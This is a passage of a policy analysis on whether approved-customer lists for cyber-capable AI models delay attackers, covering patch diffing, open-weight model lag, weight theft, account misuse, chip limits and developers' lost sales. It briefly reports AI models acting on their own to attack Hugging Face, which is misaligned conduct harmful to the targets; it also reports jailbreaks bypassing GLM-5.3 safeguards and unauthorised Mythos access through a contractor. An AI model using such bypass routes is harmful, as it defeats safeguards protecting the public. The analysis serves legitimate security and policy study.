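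Releasing a patch also creates a new danger for anyone slow to install it. An attacker can compare the program before and after the patch to work out what the flaw was. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). According to Cybersecurity Dive's article, turning a newly discovered flaw into an exploit takes minutes.

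A software maker's head start protects its customers only once they install its patches. Suppose a company on the approved list finds a flaw in its accounting program and releases a patch on Monday. A large customer installs it that night, but a small hospital plans to wait until the end of the month. Until then, the hospital may be in more danger than before, because attackers can use the patch to learn of a flaw that nobody had known about. The patch is still worth releasing, since attackers would probably have found the flaw eventually. But the benefit to the hospital depends on how quickly it installs the patch, which companies on the list can do little to change.

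Patches can clash with other software, so careful administrators test them on a few machines before installing them everywhere. In November, several large American organisations had technical failures within a week. One of them, the NSA, lost an internal network that carries classified messages on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed urgent patching. He told Fox News that agencies had been fixing flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. AI had helped to find those flaws.

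The NSA said the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Clayton's account could still be true, because routine maintenance includes installing patches. The NSA (2026) had advised patching PHP on 21 October. If Clayton is right, one of the most capable security organisations in the world was still installing those patches almost four weeks later, and had trouble doing so.

The evidence that rushed fixes caused the other failures is weaker. Stanciuc cites a Washington Sun story in which three people said Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes to flaws found by AI in conversations with members of Congress. Stanciuc's own outlet had not verified the story. In public, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Microsoft said AI was not the cause of its failure, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network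 fix it had begun installing in the summer. The government said it had no indication that the incidents were connected or that attackers had caused them.

The episode offers some support for approved lists. A longer lead would let administrators test patches properly, and the banks reportedly hurried because they knew that attackers had similar AI tools. But early access also adds to the pressure, since it lets a few large software makers find thousands of flaws within weeks and send the repairs to everyone else. A congressional official told the Sun that organisations were trying to install many patches at once. Any head start would still leave them with this work, and a government can only influence how much time they have to do it.

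AI may eventually speed up writing patches. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press in November that AI was not quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting bugs. The 2,100 fixes that Claude Security customers made in three weeks suggest that AI can already help repair many bugs when its users control the code. Even with better AI-written patches, defenders would still have to test and install them, which caused the trouble in November.

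### Defenders who are not on the list

Small hospitals and local utilities are the usual examples of defenders left off a list of large companies. Direct access to Mythos would probably be of limited use to them. They mostly run software that other companies wrote, so they can't repair its flaws themselves, and few have anyone who could direct a model to search for new ones. The specialists in Cybersecurity Dive's article say that many operators of critical infrastructure don't know how a given flaw affects their systems. These smaller organizations mainly need quick patches from their suppliers, clear advice on which to install first, and somebody to install them.

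Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to help such organisations get security tools, but adds no money to do so. The only funding provision in section 2 of the Federal Register text directs officials to look for existing grant programmes that could support applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws. Those grants might help a company build a scanner, but they wouldn't cover the hospital staff needed to act on its results.

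Anthropic's changes of 21 August suit such organisations better. It opened Mythos 5 scans to its business customers and said it was working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital's monitoring service could then use Mythos in the background and send the hospital an alert or a suggested patch. A thief who stole a hospital password could not use it to request an exploit. In the worked example, this should raise s without reducing L much. However, Anthropic said in August that the work was at an early stage, and the scanning product is of limited use to a hospital that writes little code.

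Open-source maintainers are in a different position because their repairs protect so many people. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers fixed it. Many other maintainers are unpaid and have a backlog of reports, though thousands of people use their software.

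The August announcement included a $35 million fund, which Anthropic calls the Defender Advantage Fund. It supports patching widely used projects, automating the work in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Spread over the 4,458 flaws that were waiting for a patch in November, it would come to nearly $8,000 each, which isn't obviously too little. Anthropic had earlier given $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, but this fund consists of credits for using Claude, and maintainers can't pay themselves with those. The credits will help where the model can write a patch that a maintainer only has to check, but they will help less where the maintainer has no time to check it. The first grants were to be a small number of large pilots, so most projects would have to wait.

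Independent researchers find many flaws in products that no listed company is responsible for. Anthropic's tier for exploit-writing is closed to individuals, which is understandable because a person working alone usually can't offer the safeguards it requires. But small teams still make important discoveries. In November a cybersecurity startup called Calif said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, one of the most widely used programming languages. Oracle then released a fix, and CISA urged everyone to install it. Excluding a researcher from a list makes that kind of discovery a little less likely, or leaves it to somebody with worse intentions.

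Allied governments don't know whether they can qualify. When Axios asked about this in August, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. Officials can't easily inspect foreign organisations, so they may have good reason to be careful with them.

The exclusion also harms the United States, because American companies and agencies use software that people in other countries write and maintain. If a German programmer maintains a library used in an American hospital's equipment, the hospital is safer when the programmer can find and fix the library's flaws early. Anthropic can scan the library and send the programmer a report, as it does for hundreds of projects, but that helps only if the programmer has time to read it. A closed product from a foreign company is harder to scan this way because outsiders can't see its source code. Its maker would need either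 a place on the list or a scanning service that accepts foreign customers.

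## Whether restriction slows adversaries

Defenders keep their lead only until attackers get an equally good tool, and attackers will take whichever route to it is fastest. An approved list closes one route, which is to sign up for the model like any other customer. The delay it causes is therefore

(fastest route with the list) − (fastest route without it).

The times below are invented. Day 0 is when the developer could have put a new model on general sale, with safeguards. A dash marks a route the attacker can't use.

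| Route | State agency | Criminal group | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak the public version (closed by the list) | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Use an approved company's account or employee | 30 days | 120 days | – |
| Steal the model's weights | 90 days | – | – |
| Download an equally strong open-weight model | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| Build an equally strong model | 240 days | – | – |
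| Delay caused by the list | 20 days | 90 days | 120 days |

Without a list, the criminal group jailbreaks the public version in 30 days. With a list, it needs 120 days to get into an approved company's account, so the list delays it by 90 days. The list delays the state agency by only 20 days, because the agency employs people whose job is breaking into companies.

If the approved companies tightened their security so much that the criminals would need a year to get in, the criminals would instead download the open-weight model on day 180, and the delay would rise from 90 days to 150. Tightening security further wouldn't lengthen it. Better safeguards on the public version would shorten the delay the list adds. If the criminals needed 120 days to jailbreak that version, the list wouldn't delay them at all.

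Real attackers don't know how long each route will take, and they can try several at once. If two routes each take 100 days on average, and the chance of success on each is the same every day, an attacker trying both will first succeed after about 50 days on average.

A list also can't delay attackers for longer than it lasts. The public got access to GPT-5.6 13 days after the approved companies did, so approving customers individually delayed attackers by at most 13 days. The restrictions on Mythos have lasted much longer, but since July anyone has been able to try to jailbreak the public version, Fable 5.

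### Downloading an open-weight model

An attacker without spies or a data centre can wait for an open-weight model as good as the restricted ones. The government's August framework reportedly does not restrict open-weight models, so a list can delay these attackers for roughly the length of that wait at most.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used in July to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with the most capable models. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. The other used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to exploit one weakness after another. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

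On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the range, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported a similar result, with the model matching the cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

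In both comparisons, GLM-5.2 matched models released before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, trailed the best American models when the two institutes tested it in July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which sets 41 exploit-writing tasks based on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 of the tasks on average, while K3 did so in none.

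Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find flaws and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. So a Chinese company briefly ran its own approved list. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use.

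Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors. In simulated tests, simple tricks bypassed those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Other testers were less impressed by the model's ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leaders (AsiaOne,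 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview is probably more accurate for the kind of attack GLM-5.3 can build than for how reliably it builds one.

The evidence that open models have caught up with Mythos is stronger for Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. On the first, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos came close. Neither completed the hardest range, although GPT-6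 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model with a true success rate of 20% would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in at least three of ten attempts. But given the results, a large advantage for Mythos 5 on these ranges looks unlikely.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days later, on 4 November. If the Mythos list had worked perfectly and an attacker had no other way to get a Mythos-level tool, the list would have delayed that attacker's access by about five months. This is the closest thing to a measured upper limit on what the list could achieve.

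*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training. On the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for its predecessor, K3. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the new hacking ability seems to have come with general progress in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview.

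Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would push cyber capability beyond its current limit, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. By Moonshot's count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek already scored 85.7%. The Chinese government may also restrict open models. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and limiting exports of tools that find flaws automatically, but it is unclear whether this would cover a general-purpose model with published weights.

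Open models are closer behind on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each open model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months.

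| Source | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Newer simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
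| Mozilla, September | Several | Length of task | About 4.4 months |

A list of approved companies can distort estimates like Raschka's of how far open models lag behind closed ones. He counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, so if officials delay its release by two weeks, the measured lag shrinks by two weeks, even though attackers get nothing sooner. He also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

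### Why a lag on tests differs from a lag in real attacks

A model's five-month lag on a test doesn't mean its users are five months behind in practice. Some features of the tests make attacks look easier than they are. In The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold inside the network, no human defenders respond, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The designers also made sure a path to the target exists. AISI wrote that neither of the two newer ranges Kimi completed "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

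The tests also make the closed models look more useful to attackers than they are, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, did not refuse any of AISI's tasks. An attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that answers hacking requests to a stronger one that blocks them.

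Price also matters, because attackers can make up for a cheap model's unreliability by running it many times. In AISI's July tests, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. At that rate, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts work only if the failures don't alert the victim, which the ranges don't test.

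Tests can also be too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, so the two looked similar even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, may also make it look closer to the best models than it is.

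The most worrying result for defenders involves real software rather than a cyber range. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing power. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

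GLM-5.3 could, in effect, tell from Mozilla's fixes where the flaws were, so attackers can use patches this way without a model as good as Mythos. However, this was an experiment, not a recorded attack.

### Building a strong model or copying one

A government can get models from capable laboratories in its own country, and China has several. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, reports that in CAISI's comparison of models since early 2025, the Chinese ones have improved but always stayed behind the American ones. However, the Chinese state may be able to use more capable models than those published. Moonshot has a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with its hacking skills intact, and the authorities could presumably ask for it.

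A list of approved American companies does not stop Chinese engineers from building a model from scratch. It might slow them if they rely on distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers, because they need an account to collect those answers.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a laboratory copying Fable would collect many answers about programming but hardly any about breaking into browsers. If that is what happened, withholding dangerous answers slowed a rival.

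The explanation is plausible but untested, and two facts count against it. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had little time to collect its answers and train on them. Three months later, K3.1 Pro had most of the ability K3 lacked, although Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training. A laboratory that copies a model's general programming skill may not need its hacking answers for long.

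In any case, much of any slowdown would come from the classifiers. The list is meant to keep Mythos 5, which does answer such requests, away from customers who might collect its output. An approved company could undo this by secretly passing those answers to a foreign laboratory. Anthropic might detect this through its monitoring, since distillation takes a large volume of requests.

### Stealing the weights

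The theft of a model's weights would be the worst loss, because the thief could remove the safeguards and run the model in private for as long as it stayed useful. A list of approved companies hardly affects how difficult the weights are to steal, because they sit on the developer's servers however many customers it has. The list may make stealing them more tempting to a government that can no longer open an account.

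No theft of a restricted model's weights appears to have been confirmed. But AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a secondary account, reports that researchers at a company called Cathedral got into Anthropic's office systems in October. They used an AI agent to find a way in, and reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had caught some of this before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached source code or weights. Developers may guard weights much more closely than staff messages, but the episode is still a reason to doubt that a determined intelligence service would need years to steal weights.

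### Using someone else's access

In the clearest public example of this route, a small group from a private online forum reportedly began using Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it.

A group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model by guessing where it was located online, based on what the group knew of Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group had used Mythos regularly for two weeks when the story broke and still had access, but reportedly had not used it for cyberattacks. Most of these details come from Bloomberg, which cited a person familiar with the matter and saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

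Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the systems of one of its vendors, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The company does not seem to have published the result of its investigation, so the number of people involved and what they asked the model remain unconfirmed.

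If Bloomberg's account is right, restriction delayed this group by less than a day. The incident was a poor test of officials' choice of partners, because the government had no role in access to Mythos at the time and the weak point was a contractor. Even strict vetting of banks and software companies would not have prevented it. A government list would leave the same gap unless its security rules also covered the developer's suppliers.

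Approving more organisations also gives adversaries more places to gain access. If each approved organisation has a 1% chance of losing control of its access within three months, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N organisations does so is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 18% for 20 organisations, about the size of the GPT-5.6 preview, 63% for 100, roughly the number on the Mythos annex in June, and 87% for 200. The 1% is a guess, but even a small risk per organisation adds up across lists of this size.

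A borrowed account is less useful to an adversary than stolen weights, because the developer can notice the intruder and close the account. As with jailbreaks, monitoring hinders a gang that needs access every week more than a spy who needs a single exploit.

### Making do with weaker models

An attacker needs only a model good enough for the target, which may not be the best one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find, without Mythos, many of the flaws it finds. Aisle, a security company, claimed in June that its AI system beat Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the system, but Anthropic made a similar point when it showed that much weaker models could reproduce the flaws behind the Fable 5 dispute.

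For attacks like these, a list causes no delay, because the attacker already has a tool that works. A list matters for harder attacks, such as finding an unknown flaw in a well-tested browser and chaining it with others to take over the machine. In July the best open model could not fully exploit any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, so restricting the American models still withheld a capability that open models lacked.

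A commentary published on Lawfare, a law and security site, calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and argues that governments should focus on tightening security instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro confirms much of this forecast. But a restriction that fails after five months can still be worthwhile if defenders fix enough flaws in that time. The argument is therefore stronger against a permanent list than a temporary one.

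### Which attackers a list delays

In his June letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use them. A list probably delays these attackers least. China's agencies can turn to laboratories at home, and can try theft or an insider at an approved company. They also have a reason to avoid an American company's model even when they can get it, since the company could read their requests. A poorer state with no AI industry, however, might have to wait for an open-weight model.

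Criminal groups care more about price and privacy. GLM-5.2 could do agentic work at roughly half the running cost of leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a criminal economy in which some people sell access to hacked networks, others trade in attack tools and others move the money. No single task holds most of these groups back. He argues that a private model could change their business if it helped with many tasks at once and no company monitored it. If Saxe is right, keeping the model that writes exploits best from criminals delays only part of what they do.

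Lone attackers have the fewest ways to get a capable model. They can't bribe a bank's engineer or train a model themselves. They can download one, but running it takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters, and at half a byte per parameter it would need 1.5 terabytes, far more than a desktop computer has. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes. However, a lone attacker could rent the machines, and few people would be stopped by the $1,000 for the Firefox attacks or the $42 that each successful attack by Kimi cost in AISI's tests.

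Defenders who aren't on an approved list can also use open-weight models. According to The Decoder, the AI company Hugging Face used them in July to help fend off an attack by OpenAI models that were acting on their own.

No study has isolated the effect of an approved list on any of these groups. Changes in the open-weight lag can't show it either. The lag was six to ten months in 2025 and had already narrowed to four to seven months when GLM-5.2 appeared, just as the government was starting its lists. AISI considers that it has "broadly held" since. Chips, training methods and the decisions of Chinese companies all influence the lag. To measure a list's effect, researchers would need to know when attackers first used abilities of this kind against real victims, and compare that with the timing for a similar model released without a list. But victims often don't know which tool an attacker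 used, and developers have released too few of these models for a fair comparison.

### Limits on computing power

Limits on advanced chips make it slower and more expensive to build a strong model and to run many copies of it. They do little to stop someone who has a stolen password or who needs to run an existing model only a few times.

Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China would be unable to build a competitive frontier model because it lacked the most advanced chips and enough data. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results make that prediction look too confident, though the limits may still have had some effect. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may also have got round the chip limits. The White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips for K3.

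Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees the rule, and it is too early to measure the rule's effect.

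Even a chip rule that worked perfectly would leave other open models available. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model. On 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind the closed leaders, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If every Chinese open model had vanished that day, an attacker relying on downloads would have been another 84 days behind. That delay is useful and several times longer than the GPT-5.6 list lasted, but it is a measure of general ability, and Raschka did not compare the two models on hacking.

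Chip limits and lists can strengthen each other, because chip limits lengthen the slow route that remains after a list closes a fast one. If chip limits add those 84 days to the download in the invented example, the download takes 264 days instead of 180, and the list delays the lone attacker by 204 days instead of 120. The list still delays the criminal group by only 90 days and the state agency by only 20, because both get in through an approved company. To delay them further, the government would have to make approved companies harder to break into.

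## What restriction costs US developers and their customers

A restriction can cost American companies money in several ways. It delays the developer's sales. Companies that build products on the model lose access to it, or have to wait while approved competitors use it. Other firms can't plan, because they don't know which model officials will restrict next or for how long. Nationality rules can also shut out foreign staff and customers. Sales data from the summer of 2026 give a fairly good idea of what the developers lost, but there is much less evidence on the other costs.

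### How long the delays were

Fable 5 was off sale for 19 days, from the evening of 12 June to 1 July. For 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July, only approved companies could use GPT-5.6.

Models go out of date quickly, so losing a few weeks of sales can matter. Anthropic released its next major model, Opus 5, on 24 July, 45 days after Fable 5 first went on sale, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 42% of that time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview began, and the restriction covered 19% of that period. Across the industry, the investor Tunguz (2026) counted two new models every three days in August. At that rate, developers would release about 13 models during a 19-day suspension, though few of them would compete directly with Fable 5.

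The government may not have caused all of the GPT-5.6 delay. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported on the first day of the preview that people at OpenAI would spend two more weeks trying to break the model before launch. Two weeks from 26 June is 10 July, a day after the public release. If OpenAI would have run those tests anyway, the government's request barely delayed the release. But OpenAI may have planned the tests to fill a wait it already expected.

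### What the developers lost in sales

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly during the ban. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these models, cites Financial Times figures that put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. By late August, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter, to over $40 billion, and the newspaper attributed much of the rise to the launch of GPT-5.6.

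These figures allow a rough upper estimate of what the delays cost. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable 5 made up 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. At July's revenue rate, that share is worth about $7.4 billion a year, or $390 million over 19 days. The true loss was probably smaller, because customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime and Ramp's sample over-represents technology companies. If GPT-5.6 accounted for OpenAI's entire increase in annualised revenue, about $10 billion, its 13-day delay cost roughly $370 million. Each sum is less than 1% of the company's annual revenue at the summer's rate.

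Developers may have received some of this money later instead of losing it. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* uses card payments from another financial company's customers. Its index of AI spending fell from 782 in May to 474 in June, then rose to 990 in July. Combined with each developer's share, the index implies that spending on Anthropic roughly tripled between June and July, while spending on OpenAI rose by a quarter. This is consistent with customers delaying purchases until the new models were available. However, Fable 5 made up too little of Anthropic's sales for its absence to explain much of a 39% fall in June, and Slash warns that occasional large bills make its figures volatile.

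There is no sign that many businesses left Anthropic altogether. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the share of businesses paying the company rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, the month of the ban, and reached 43.8% in August. This share would not fall if customers stayed but spent less.

Anthropic had to tell investors about its troubles with the government before selling shares to the public. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, summarizes the prospectus. In it, Anthropic warned of possible "material revenue losses" from events that began in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also warned of reputational harm from the June export controls and said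 similar actions could happen again. The report gives no figure for sales lost in June.

That dispute with the Pentagon is also the clearest case of a customer leaving. The department said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026), but it had started moving months before the export controls.

Investors reacted mildly. Contracts that let traders bet on Anthropic's share price before it was listed fell by about 4% on the news and then more than recovered, according to Oninvest. The forecasting company FutureSearch rebuilt its financial model of Anthropic six days into the ban. Its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left the central estimate of revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, largely because Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool ran on models that the order didn't cover.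 The forecast changed mainly for bad outcomes. FutureSearch lowered the bottom of its range for Anthropic's value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the controls.

Fable 5 sold less well than expected after its return. Ramp blames the price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers charge.) Anthropic's own rules didn't help, since subscribers were due to pay extra to use Fable 5 after 7 July. On 12 July, Willison thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access, which by then came from Anthropic's subscription plans rather than the ban. The ban may still have contributed, because the stricter classifier that Anthropic added to get the model back interrupted more ordinary programming work.

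### Companies that build on the models

A company that had already built Fable 5 into a product lost part of that product in one evening. Few companies can have been in that position only three days after launch. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the ban's effects on the market, cites the research firm Forrester, which judged that direct losses were limited because businesses hadn't yet integrated the model deeply. By the same reasoning, the same order six months after launch would have done much more damage.

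Being left out of the GPT-5.6 preview usually cost a company little. Terra cost $15 per million output tokens, half as much as GPT-5.5. A startup that generated a billion tokens a month could have saved about $15,000 a month by switching, so waiting 13 days cost it around $6,500. A startup might have lost more if a direct competitor was among the 20 approved companies and launched a better product in that time, but no such case seems to be on record. Security firms left off the Mythos 5 list are the most likely to have lost contracts, because they waited longer and the model's restricted abilities are close to what they sell.

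The length of a delay is a poor measure of the harm uncertainty causes, because customers have to decide before they know how long the delay will last. On 18 June, FutureSearch's middle estimate for Fable 5's return was 22 July, but its 80% range ran to the end of January 2027. A bank deciding that week whether to build on the model had to allow for about a one-in-ten chance that it would still be unavailable in February. The model came back 13 days later, but that didn't help a bank that had already chosen an alternative.

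Firms can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier ready, but they must then test and maintain two systems. They may also need lawyers. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that rules based on nationality could apply to foreign contractors and affiliates, and to automated agents that pass requests to a controlled model without anyone logging in. The law firm expected the same problem with any future model that officials consider a security risk. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it asked for a "durable, transparent process" so that defenders and others could be certain of their access.

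Slash found that 15.4% of software companies and startups with meaningful spending on OpenAI or Anthropic paid both in July, down from 26.8% in June. If the ban had frightened small firms into using two suppliers, one would expect that share to rise. Some firms may have arranged a backup through a cloud provider, which would not appear in these figures.

### Foreign staff and customers

The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models, which they may have helped to build. Lutnick's second letter restored their access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. The rule also worried Anthropic's competitors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had stressed to the government that AI needs the best people from around the world, according to 赵's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, a Chinese article that cites The Information.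 An engineer considering a move to California might reasonably ask whether she could lose access to her own work overnight. No published evidence shows that anyone resigned or turned down a job because of the rule, but two weeks is a short time for such an effect to appear.

Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 for the same 19 days as Americans. The foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5, because the list of 26 June contained only US organisations. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, during the ban, so it evidently didn't expect to lose its foreign business. But *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that the suspension had raised doubts abroad about the reliability of American AI. Foreign firms have more reason for such doubts than American ones, because the order was aimed at foreigners. Lost foreign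 business could become the largest cost, but the spending data cover mostly American businesses, so nobody can yet say how many foreign customers acted on their doubts.

### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

Several commentators predicted that the restrictions would send customers to China's cheap open-weight models. Kitson (2026) summarises a CNBC report to that effect in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. The timing made this plausible, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 four days after Fable 5 became unavailable.

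*Quantitative Analysis* tested the prediction with traffic data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. The last row of this table gives the combined share of the five Chinese developers the study lists.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
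| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The traffic figures don't establish the study's conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points from its peak and GLM's rose 6.7, but the Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly, so GLM's gains were matched by losses at other Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek. The peak was also an unusually high starting point for Anthropic, because Fable 5 came out that week. Total traffic on the site was growing, and Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was over a fifth higher than in the week before the launch. Some developers may well have replaced Fable 5 with GLM-5.2, but many would have tried a strong new model at a tenth of the price even without a ban.

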